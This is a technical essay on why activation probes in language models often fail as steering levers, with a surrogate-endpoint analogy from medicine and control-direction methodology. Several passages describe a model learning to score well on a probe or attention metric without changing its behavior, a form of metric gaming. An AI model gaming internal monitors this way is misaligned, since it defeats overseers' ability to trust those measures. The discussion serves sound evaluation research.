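The sparse autoencoder was poor. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active per token, which is too many to be sparse for an activation of 3,584 numbers, and the paper doesn't report how accurately the features reconstruct the activations. Fixing features at hazard levels, doubling those levels and fixing random features all left every output unchanged. Basu and colleagues conclude that later layers compensated for the edit, but those layers would have had to compensate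 completely in every case. More likely, the edit was too small or never took effect. The team could have checked this with an edit large enough to disrupt any model.

In the experiment with named concepts, by contrast, almost any edit changed the answers. At least for the baseline, the team sampled Steerling's answers at random instead of always taking the most likely word, so the same case could get different advice if run again. Steerling detected 36% of the physician-written hazards. If the edits had only made it answer again with the same 36% chance of success, they would have "corrected" 36% of the missed hazards and "lost" 64% of the detected ones. The random control came close to this, correcting 31% and losing 62%. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing the concepts behind a harmful output does fix it, but the report comes from Guide Labs, the company that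 built Steerling-8B.

### Five causes of failure

The triage study combines several problems that can each make steering fail after a strong probe result. Different observations would reveal them.

| Cause | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The probe learned a correlate of the concept | The probe fails on cases where the concept and the correlate come apart |
| The information is present, but the model doesn't use it | The probe passes that test, yet removing all trace of the concept leaves the output unchanged |
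| The steering direction is wrong | Patching in whole activations from a run with the right behavior works, although the steering vector doesn't |
| Later layers undo the effect | The effect appears just after the edit and then fades, and holding later components at their original values restores it |
| The behavioral measure missed the change | People who read the answers without knowing which ones are steered find a difference |

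### Correlates and unused information

Truth probes are a known example of the first cause. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which such probes failed on negated statements. A probe that detects truth should classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" correctly.

The cause of the gap between probe results and behavior is less clear in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A linear probe separates the answerable questions in the SelfAware dataset (about 2,340) from the unanswerable ones (about 1,030) with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind). But the model declines to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals seem to have little to do with answerability.

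The model seems to represent this information without using it, but a probe could also do well by recognizing where a question came from, as in the triage study. The answerable questions come from existing collections such as TriviaQA, while the dataset's creators assembled the unanswerable ones, which are often subjective or about the future. Declining can also be the right response to an answerable question if the model doesn't know the answer. These figures also come only from observation, without steering.

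In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) steered models on questions that come with a passage of text. They computed a mean-difference direction at each layer and several token positions, tried adding each one, and kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". Adding this direction strongly enough made the models abstain in about 96% of cases, including on answerable questions. The direction therefore controls whether a model abstains but doesn't make it better at judging when to. When the direction was used as a classifier on new datasets, its recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained probe. This suggests that the probe had partly learned features of the dataset it was trained on.

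Counting errors provide better evidence that a model can contain information that doesn't reach its output. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with about 30 billion parameters that count small numbers of items accurately but fail on larger ones. A linear probe could still recover the count when the model's answer was wrong. The average activations for neighboring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighboring low counts. Suppressing some MLP components in late layers raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low counts.

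A probe can recover a count approximately even when the model's representation is too imprecise for it to state the exact number. Suppose the averages for neighboring counts are four standard deviations apart at the low end and one at the high end. Choosing the nearest average then gives the wrong count 5% of the time for low counts and 62% of the time for high ones. A probe could still easily distinguish 20 from 30, and its output would correlate highly with the true count.

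*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that changing the output of late MLP layers fixed 20–25% of held-out failures in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in a Gemma model. Steering could change the answers in both families, but it improved results on some lists at the expense of others. When the models had to enumerate the items, the gap disappeared in three of them, so those models could produce the right count in another way. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar error as a routing failure. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* found that single-digit counts were still decodable at the final layer, which places the problem in the step from the last activation to the word probabilities.

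### Directions that do not produce the behavior

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented places and things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the real cases from the invented ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But steering with the mean difference between invented and real cases backfired, making the model refuse less often and fabricate more answers.

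The researchers also built a direction from the model's output weights, by subtracting the weights for confident opening words such as "The" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Steering with it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% without causing refusals on real questions. The model could therefore be steered at those layers, but the mean difference was the wrong direction to use. For a simpler behavior, whether the model wraps its JSON output in code marks, an output-based direction both detected the marks and removed them from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did.

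For geometric reasons, steering with the mean difference worked better than steering with a good probe in most of Sadeghi and Becker's tests. But the mean difference captures every average difference between two sets of prompts, and prompts about invented places may differ from others in ways unrelated to refusing.

Some probes detect a property that steering may be unable to produce, whichever direction is used. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. After the first 48 tokens of reasoning on a logic problem, before the model had stated an answer, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be correct. The model's confidence in its own words predicted this with an AUROC of 0.515.

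Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained adapters. None consistently improved the answers. In the most direct attempt, Kirin trained an adapter by rewarding success. The adapter's reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. Unlike in the triage study's autoencoder experiment, the editing procedure itself clearly worked. An edit of zero strength reproduced the original output exactly, and stronger edits had larger effects that lasted for about 32 tokens.

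The evidence that steering failed is limited because the tests were small and used directions from older probes, not the one that scored 0.758. The probe may also partly detect how hard a question is. On a second set of questions, simple features of the question combined with the model's confidence predicted success about as well as the activations did. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time.

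Another, more basic reason to expect failure is that adding the same vector to every logic problem can't supply the right answers, since one answer may be "true" and the next "false". At most, the vector could encourage a general habit, such as checking each step, that makes success more likely. Kirin suspects that nothing in training connects the directions in which researchers can push the model to the success the probe detects, and that the connection would have to be trained in.

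Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit on factual questions. Steering toward "unknown" made their three models abstain on many questions that they had answered wrongly with low confidence, far more often than steering along a random direction with the same side effect. On questions that the models got wrong but could answer correctly on another try, steering toward "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors in the three models, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These percentages are rough because each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, but they are no evidence that the steering helped the models retrieve the correct answers.

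### Effects that fade in later layers

An edit can also have its intended effect at first but lose it in later layers. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read short stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the model's activations. But when the researchers steered with a probe's weights at a single layer, the effect appeared at that layer and vanished within a few more, and the ratings did not change. Steering at every layer from 7 to 14 produced an effect that lasted to the output.

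They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a change to an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found and named one form of this, in which ablating one attention layer of a language model leads another layer to make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They traced part of it to the model's final normalization step, which rescales the activation, and part to neurons that normally counteract an earlier component and do so less when that component is removed.

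Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation is already present before the damage, rather than being a response to it as the term suggests. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts 40% of whatever the first contributes, leaving 6. Ablating the first component removes its 10 but also the 4 that the later one was subtracting, so the score falls by 6 rather than 10. The later component follows the same rule throughout, even though it appears to respond to the ablation.

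To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They set those neurons' signal to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

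$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and $\gamma$ measures its response to the earlier signal. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas the contribution of a unit that only switched on after damage would stay flat and then jump. The slope was negative in 52 of the 68, so those units opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at new doses with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The responses leveled off beyond full reversal.

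The same idea applies to steering. Under the 40% rule above, adding 5 to the first component's output raises the score by 3, and adding 10 raises it by 6. Later layers that offset a fixed share of the push weaken steering but can't cancel it unless that share is 100%. If they instead restored the original value whatever the push, stronger steering wouldn't help. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by steering at several strengths, and in the triage study stronger steering did correct more hazards.

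Self-repair may not explain the fading in *Stories in Space*. When Bigelow and colleagues steered with a mean-difference direction, a single layer was enough. If later layers undid any change to a story's represented mood, they should have undone that one too, so the probe's direction may have been part of the problem. The probe at each later layer also has its own weights, so the edit could remain in the activations without changing those probes' readings. Steering at eight layers also makes a larger total change than steering at one. A single edit of the same total length would test whether size explains the difference, and holding the later components at their unsteered values would test self-repair.

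### When the measure is at fault

The phrase list in the triage study counted many correct answers as failures, but a poor measure can also make a failure look like a success. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) describes steering meant to reduce stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions, some with a definite answer and some without. The bias score improved, but largely because the model chose "unknown" far more often. On questions about religion, the steering changed the answer to "unknown" for 80% of the questions without a definite answer and 83% of those with one. Accuracy on the questions with a definite answer fell from 48% to 8%.

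Instructing the model to abstain, without steering, had a similar effect. On questions about age, the instruction raised the share of "unknown" answers from 2% to 23% and lowered the rate of stereotyped answers from 52% to 32%. An improved bias score is therefore weak evidence that the steering changed how the model represents the groups in the questions.

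## When an internal score can stand in for behavior

Behavioral measures take work to build and can be wrong, like the triage study's phrase list. A probe score is exact and takes almost no computation, so researchers may be tempted to report it instead of the behavior. Medical researchers call a measure used this way a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines it as something that trials measure instead of a patient's symptoms, functioning or survival because they expect it to predict the treatment's effect on them. For example, trials of blood pressure treatments may measure blood pressure after two months because strokes and deaths take years to accumulate.

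### Manipulation checks and outcomes

In psychology, a manipulation check tests whether an experiment changed what it was supposed to change. A researcher who wants to know whether sadness makes people more generous might show them a sad film, ask how sad they feel, and then see how much they donate to charity. The sadness rating is the manipulation check and the donation is the outcome. If the ratings don't rise, the researcher can learn little about sadness from the donations, and even if they do, the researcher still has to look at the donations to find out whether sadness affects generosity.

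In a steering experiment, the probe score is a manipulation check and the model's answers are the outcome. The check can also be one that the intervention passes automatically. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, trained a probe, used its weights as the steering direction, and chose the strength separately for each activation. Their probe computes log-odds $g$ from an activation and converts them to a probability. A push of $\alpha$ along the probe's weight vector $w$ raises the log-odds by $\alpha\|w\|$, so the strength that brings the probability up to a target $p_0$ is

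$$\alpha = \frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - g}{\|w\|}.$$

A target probability of 0.9999 corresponds to log-odds of 9.21. Suppose $w$ has length 1.5 and the probe's log-odds start at −1.29, a probability of 0.22. The push must then raise the log-odds by 10.5, so $\alpha$ = 10.5/1.5 = 7. After the push, the probe's probability is 0.9999 whatever the rest of the model does with the activation.

Gao and colleagues report that this succeeded 100% of the time on four datasets, steering both toward and away from each concept. That confirms that the code solved the equation, but the steering strengths it needed are more informative. The medians ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but the largest strength was 249, and an edit that large may disturb much else in the model.

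Reaching the target doesn't guarantee good text, so the researchers ran a separate test. They steered a model's responses to 100 neutral prompts about movies, with three random seeds each, and a language model that wasn't told which method had produced each text rated the target sentiment from 1 to 10. Unsteered text averaged 1.74 and text steered with RAPTOR averaged 2.88. The edit that moved the probe's output almost to certainty raised the average rating by 1.14 points.

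An older probing method, GCS, reached only 2.14. Both methods set their strength by the same rule, so each should score perfectly on its own probe. Yet in the judged test, the only one that could distinguish them, RAPTOR's effect on the text was almost three times as large. The test didn't include the mean difference, which usually steered better than a good probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

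The averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every compared output was valid. This filter would hide any damage from steering that made a text unusable, so the paper's finding of no loss in quality is weak. The judge's rating of "overall steering success" is also hard to interpret, because even unsteered text scored 5.61, compared with 6.05 for RAPTOR.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he wanted a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate to double as a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Prentice wrote his criteria for the time until an event such as death, but for a yes-or-no outcome the first two become

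$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(T \mid S) \neq P(T).$$

The first requirement is much more demanding than the second. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help us predict the outcome any better. The second requires only that the surrogate predict the outcome. Prentice also required that any effect of the treatment on the surrogate change the average outcome, which rules out cases where effects on different patients cancel.

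Imagine 1,000 answers from a model without steering and 1,000 with it, sorted by whether a probe gives them a high honesty score:

| | Honest, high score | Honest, low score | Honest overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Steered | 495 of 900 | 25 of 100 | 520 of 1,000 |

The score predicts honesty in both rows, and steering raises the share of high scores from 50% to 90%. If the first criterion held, the unsteered honesty rates of 80% for high scores and 20% for low scores would still apply under steering, and 740 answers would be honest. Only 520 are honest, and the rate for high scores falls to 55%.

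Applied studies often use a looser version. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions. The treatment must significantly affect both the outcome and the surrogate, the two must be correlated, and the effect on the outcome must lose statistical significance after adjustment for the surrogate. A small study can meet the last condition by accident because it may have too little data to detect a remaining effect. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, point out another weakness of the adjustment. The surrogate is measured after treatment, so a third factor can influence both it and the outcome even in a randomized trial. Estimating how much of an effect passes through the surrogate is a causal mediation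 problem and requires its own assumptions.

### Why correlation is not enough

The standard warning about relying on a stand-in measure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppress those beats to save lives. The trial first gave patients a drug and randomized only those whose irregular beats it suppressed, so the treatment had passed its manipulation check before the comparison began. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

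Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe this as a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen because the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, because something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome, or because the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others. All three causes can occur in a language model. A steering vector may raise an honesty score while damaging the model's recall of facts. Easy questions may produce both high probe scores and correct answers. Steering may raise the score mostly on prompts that the model already answered honestly.

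A correlation across patients therefore differs from a correlation across treatments. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, call them individual-level and trial-level surrogacy. In breast cancer, patients with no detectable tumor left after drug treatment had a much lower risk of recurrence or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on tumor disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on recurrence or death (a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.03). For disease-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in one type of early breast cancer, the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.85.

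Part of the explanation may be that doctors saw the surrogate and acted on it. If they then gave more aggressive therapy to patients whose tumors remained, that would have narrowed the difference between the drugs. This is roughly similar to later layers in a model offsetting part of an edit.

Irpan and colleagues tested two kinds of training that reduced sycophancy about equally but, in one model, had opposite effects on the distance between activations. In that model, the training's effect on the distance therefore did not predict its effect on sycophancy.

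### How far the medical comparison fits

The idea of a surrogate comes from medicine and only partly fits language models. The intervention corresponds to the treatment, the prompts to the patients, and the probe score to the surrogate. A medical trial can observe each patient's outcome under either the drug or placebo, but not both. Models are easier to study in this respect because researchers can run the same prompt with and without an edit and see directly whether the answers improved on the same prompts where the score rose.

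The main reason for using a surrogate, which is to save time, is also weaker for language models than for clinical trials. In the trials of disease-free survival, it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. A language model produces an answer in seconds, so an internal score saves real effort only when the behavior is rare, dangerous to elicit, or time-consuming to judge, as with long pieces of writing.

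In other respects the comparison makes internal scores look more reliable than they are. A blood pressure drug changes the reading only by acting on the body, whereas steering along a probe's direction sets the probe's reading directly. Researchers can also train a model on the score itself for thousands of steps, while a patient's body isn't trained to produce good readings.

Evidence about a surrogate is tied to the setting it came from, in both medicine and language models. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have stretched the warning from the arrhythmia trial to cover kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied. The change in setting is at least as large when a probe validated on one model under steering is used on a new model under fine-tuning.

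### Training that optimizes an internal score

*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) tests what happens when training maximizes an internal score. The paper studies in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which fine-tuning can weaken. A model that learns from examples should react when their labels are scrambled. He and Hu measured this reaction in the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Their score is the distance between the last prompt token's attention weights with correct labels and its weights with scrambled ones, averaged over the heads in layers 8 to 16.

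If a head spreads its attention over two tokens as (0.6, 0.4) in one case and (0.4, 0.6) in the other, the distance is 0.28. If it puts all its attention on one token in one case and on a different token in the other, the distance is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.414), the maximum. The corresponding measure of behavior is the model's accuracy with correct examples minus its accuracy with scrambled ones.

He and Hu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in four ways, each for 5,000 steps on the same instructions. They froze the attention weights' parameters, froze the MLP layers, trained everything, or trained everything while rewarding a high attention score:

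$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} - 0.05 \times \text{attention score}.$$

They used separate sets of 500 examples for the reward and for the evaluation, after mistakenly using one set for both in a first run. They also tested general knowledge with 240 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, where random guessing would get 25% right.

| Model | Attention score | Accuracy gap, question answering | Accuracy gap, arbitrary labels | MMLU |
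|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.516 | not reported | 30.6 points | 37.1% |
| Attention frozen | 0.492 | 2.5 points | 30.2 points | 33.8% |
| MLP layers frozen | 0.482 | 0.5 points | 27.5 points | 34.2% |
| Everything trained | 0.500 | 3.5 points | 18.8 points | 37.5% |
| Everything trained, score rewarded | 1.413 | −1.0 points | 35.2 points | 27.9% |

The reward pushed the score almost to its maximum, but on question answering the model did no better with correct examples than with scrambled ones. This was possible because the score could rise even while the model attended less to the labels. The token that received the most attention was a label 58% of the time before fine-tuning but only 26% of the time afterward, when it was otherwise mostly punctuation, formatting or other words from the examples. He and Hu prove that a model can reach the maximum by attending to one formatting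 token when the examples are correct and another when they are scrambled, and the loss rewards this as much as attending to the right labels.

The evidence that behavior didn't follow is weaker than the first gap suggests. On question answering, all four models were within 3.5 points of zero, with a sampling error of up to about 4.6 points, so the test could hardly have shown that rewarding the score did worse than ordinary training. The other behavioral test gives two classes arbitrary labels, so a model can tell which is which only from the examples. On that test, the model trained with the reward had the largest gap, 35.2 points, against 18.8 for the same training without the reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The reward may have protected some of the ability that ordinary fine-tuning weakened. Compared with the original model, though, its score nearly tripled while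 its gap grew by 4.6 points, which is well within the error.

The drop in MMLU to nearly the level of guessing is the clearest sign of harm, but it comes from one run. In another version of the training, which kept attention close to the original model's, results ranged from 31.3% to 42.9% across three random seeds. The paper also reports an attention score of 1.418 for another range of layers. That score is above the mathematical maximum, so at least one of the paper's numbers is wrong.

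Goodhart's law describes how optimizing for a measure can make it less informative. For example, training against a probe can teach a model to score well on the probe without changing the behavior the probe was supposed to track. He and Hu tried to prevent this by shrinking the reward whenever correct examples failed to help the model. The score still reached 1.397, and MMLU accuracy was 28.3%. They suggest a stronger penalty might work.

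### An older case: debiasing word embeddings

The same problem arose before today's language models, in word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. These vectors absorb stereotypes from text, so "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction and removed it from every word's vector, except for words such as "mother" that are about gender. A bias score that measures the component along that direction then falls to zero by construction.

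In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg examined what gender associations remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with each gender in the original embedding and had an algorithm sort the words' debiased vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words. Words stereotyped as female still lay near one another, even though the vectors no longer differed along the one direction the score measured.

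That result is only about the embedding, and doesn't establish that a system built on the debiased vectors treats people unfairly. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues made embeddings more or less biased in several ways, trained hundreds of models on them, and measured bias in two applications: working out whom a pronoun refers to, and detecting hate speech. They found no correlation between the embedding's bias score and the application's bias that held reliably across tasks and languages. Because they varied the intervention many times and compared the changes, their study is much closer to a trial-level test than one that correlates a score with behavior in a single model.

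### Evidence that would justify using the score alone

Before reporting only an internal score, a team would have to measure both the score and the behavior under many interventions, including different directions, layers and training methods, and some interventions that fail. The team would then fit the change in behavior to the change in the score and test the fit on interventions it had left out. Manyara and colleagues recommend the same for medical surrogates, and recommend reporting the slope, the strength of the association and the uncertainty of the predictions. The team should leave out whole methods, because leaving out one strength of a vector while keeping the others would be too easy a test.

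The fit also determines how much the score has to change to predict a change in behavior, a minimum that Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect. Suppose each one-point increase in a probe's average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, goes with a 0.5 percentage point increase in honest answers, and predictions for new interventions are accurate to within 8 percentage points. A 10-point rise in the score then predicts a change in honest answers of between −3 and 13 percentage points, so honesty may not improve. The score has to rise by more than 16 points before the whole range is above zero.

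Such evidence would cover interventions that edit the score directly or train against it only if the tests included interventions of that kind. It would also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, trial-level $R^2$ for one surrogate was 0.98 in 10 early trials and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22, and Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the new treatments that patients could receive afterward. A new model or training method would likewise require new behavioral tests. A score for honesty doesn't measure lost knowledge or needless refusals, so the team would still have to measure those separately.

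Without this evidence, an internal score can still help a team choose what to test. Drug developers use surrogates this way in early trials to decide which treatments deserve a larger study. If a team screens 200 steering vectors with a probe and tests the 10 highest-scoring ones on behavior, a misleading probe may lead the team to discard some good vectors, but the behavioral tests can still expose bad ones among the 10.

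## Comparing an intervention with random and matched alternatives

In the imagined honesty experiment, steering raised the number of honest answers from 108 to 156 out of 200. Suppose the team repeats the run with 20 random vectors of the same length and gets 125 honest answers on average. A random vector then raises the count by 17 on average, perhaps because it disrupts the model's tendency to go along with the prompt. To learn what the honesty vector adds, the team has to compare it with control directions, which are vectors that share some of its properties but not its concept.

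### What each control rules out

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The model already behaved this way | Any push of this size would do the same |
| Random direction of equal length | An arbitrary push does the same | Any push along directions the model uses heavily would work |
| Random direction within the main activation subspace | A push along the directions in which activations vary most does the same | The same examples would give as good a vector with meaningless labels |
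| Sign-shuffled direction from the same data | The labels don't matter | The labels track another concept too |
| Reversed direction | The push does general damage, which has the same effect in either direction | The vector controls something broader than the concept |
| Direction for another concept | Any meaningful vector works | A concept nobody tested would work |

Random directions are the most common control and one of the easiest to beat. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 5,120-dimensional activations that is 0.014, so random directions are almost perpendicular to the target. They also mostly miss the few directions along which activations vary most. For a harder control, researchers can find those directions with principal component analysis (PCA) and draw random mixtures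 of the top few.

Sign-shuffled directions match the real one even more closely. Researchers often compute a mean-difference direction from pairs, such as a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same question. To make a sign-shuffled version, they flip a coin for each pair to decide which answer counts as positive, then average the differences as before.

A vector can have a larger effect than random directions but a smaller one than other non-random directions. When Shih and colleagues restored correct answers in a Qwen model, their task vector had 54% of the effect of a full patch, compared with 17.5% for a random direction of equal length and 61–67% for three other non-random directions. In their Llama model, the task vector had 82% of the effect, and no comparison direction exceeded 8.5%. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore asks for three results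 together. For example, a "Paris" direction should make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, a "Tokyo" direction should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither.

Even then, the vector may not be the only one that works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to working ones for formality, politeness and sentiment. This changed the steered outputs by an average of only 0.12–0.13 standard deviations. If random directions do almost nothing alone, adding them to a working vector should also do little, so many different vectors will pass the same test.

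### Matching the dose

All these comparisons require interventions of comparable strength, which vectors of equal length don't guarantee. Activations differ in size between layers and models, so *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* sets the strength as a fraction of the typical activation's length. This helps, but it doesn't make interventions equally strong. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the size of the intervention also grew with activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore produced a change 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the paper attributes a collapse in the text's coherence to this difference.

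Directions can also differ in how much they disturb a model per unit of length. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) argues this from an example in which a vector for deference broke a model's output at a multiplier of 3, while a vector for autonomy did not. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the push had a length of about 86 for deference and about 32 for autonomy. The example therefore doesn't show whether the direction or the length of the push broke the output.

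A better approach is to match how much each vector changes the model's predictions. If $p$ holds the next-token probabilities without steering and $q$ those with it, their KL divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is 0 when nothing changes, 0.02 when a 50–50 choice becomes 60–40, and 0.10 when it becomes 71–29. Researchers choose text unrelated to the target behavior, set a budget such as 0.10, and adjust each vector's strength until its average KL on that text meets the budget. Sadeghi and Becker used a budget like this to compare probes with mean differences.

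For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, the average KL is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the activation. KL is zero at $c = 0$ and can't be negative, so its curve starts flat and has no term proportional to $c$. Doubling a small $c$ therefore quadruples the KL.

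For example, two directions of length 1 might have $v^\top F v$ equal to 4 and 0.04. At equal small strengths, the first disturbs the output 100 times as much as the second. The first reaches $\kappa = 0.1$ at a strength of 0.22, while the second needs 2.24. A control of equal length might therefore look harmless only because it barely changes the output.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows that the KL approximation equals half the variance of the changes in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If we raise one logit of a 50–50 choice by 0.4, the variance is 0.04 and the formula gives 0.02, almost exactly the true KL. If we raise both logits by 0.4, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. The formula is accurate only for small changes. If we raise one logit by 4, it gives 2, but the true KL is 1.33.

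The same reasoning shows what remains free once the budget is fixed. Let $\nabla s$ be the direction in activation space that raises a behavior score $s$ fastest. A small push of strength $c$ changes the score by about $c\,(v \cdot \nabla s)$, and the budget sets that strength at

$$c \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}}.$$

A test of specificity should compare how much each vector changes the behavior for the same disturbance. Holding $\kappa$ fixed allows this comparison, because a vector can then do better only by changing the behavior more.

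The match holds only for the neutral text and number of tokens the researchers used. A vector that is harmless on that text may still be disruptive on the test prompts. *FishBack* (2026) instead measures side effects as the KL divergence over only the words unrelated to the concept.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots the behavior against steering strength. If a vector controls a concept, stronger steering usually increases the effect only over a limited range.

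*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model that is playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The model's probability of cooperating was 39% without steering, 51% at strength 5, 82% at 10 and 97% at 15, and it stayed near 95% up to strength 40. But the model's text had visibly deteriorated by strength 10 and was repetitive nonsense by 20. The measure compares the probabilities of just two words, so it can be calculated even when the model can no longer write coherently. An earlier version of the paper reported a dip at strength 5, which disappeared with another sample of prompts.

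With free text, the curve often rises and then falls, because strong steering can break down the text until it no longer expresses the concept. But in the study of the 35B model, moderate steering toward tool use made performance worse, while strong steering produced a new, stable pattern of behavior. For persistence, stronger steering only suppressed the model's usual tendency to ask the user, without producing a new behavior.

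An effect can therefore be causal even if its curve isn't monotonic. But comparing vectors at only one strength is risky, because one vector may be past its peak while another has yet to reach it. If researchers pick the best strength for their own vector and test controls only at that strength, the comparison favors their vector.

### SteerCheck's 960 controls

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) took most of these precautions in one experiment. They built a mean-difference direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and applied it at layer 28. On 128 questions with two possible answers, they measured the change in the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer. As controls, they drew 320 random directions, 320 random mixtures of the top eight principal components and 320 sign-shuffled directions. They adjusted the strength of every vector to give an average KL of 0.09–0.11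 on neutral text, without using the behavioral results, and fixed the pass criteria in advance.

The real direction's effect was 4.23. The last two columns of the table describe each family's cosine similarity with it.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the real direction | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
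| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The criterion was a p-value below .01 against every family, so the direction passed against two families and narrowly failed against the sign-shuffled one. The p-values come from counting. If $k$ of $B$ controls do at least as well as the real direction, then

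$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With three tests, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 3 and the next by 2, and leaves the largest unchanged. If a corrected value is then smaller than the one before it, it is raised to match. An intervention that beats all 320 random directions has a corrected p-value of 3 × 1/321 = .00935. The sign-shuffled result is 5/321 = .01558.

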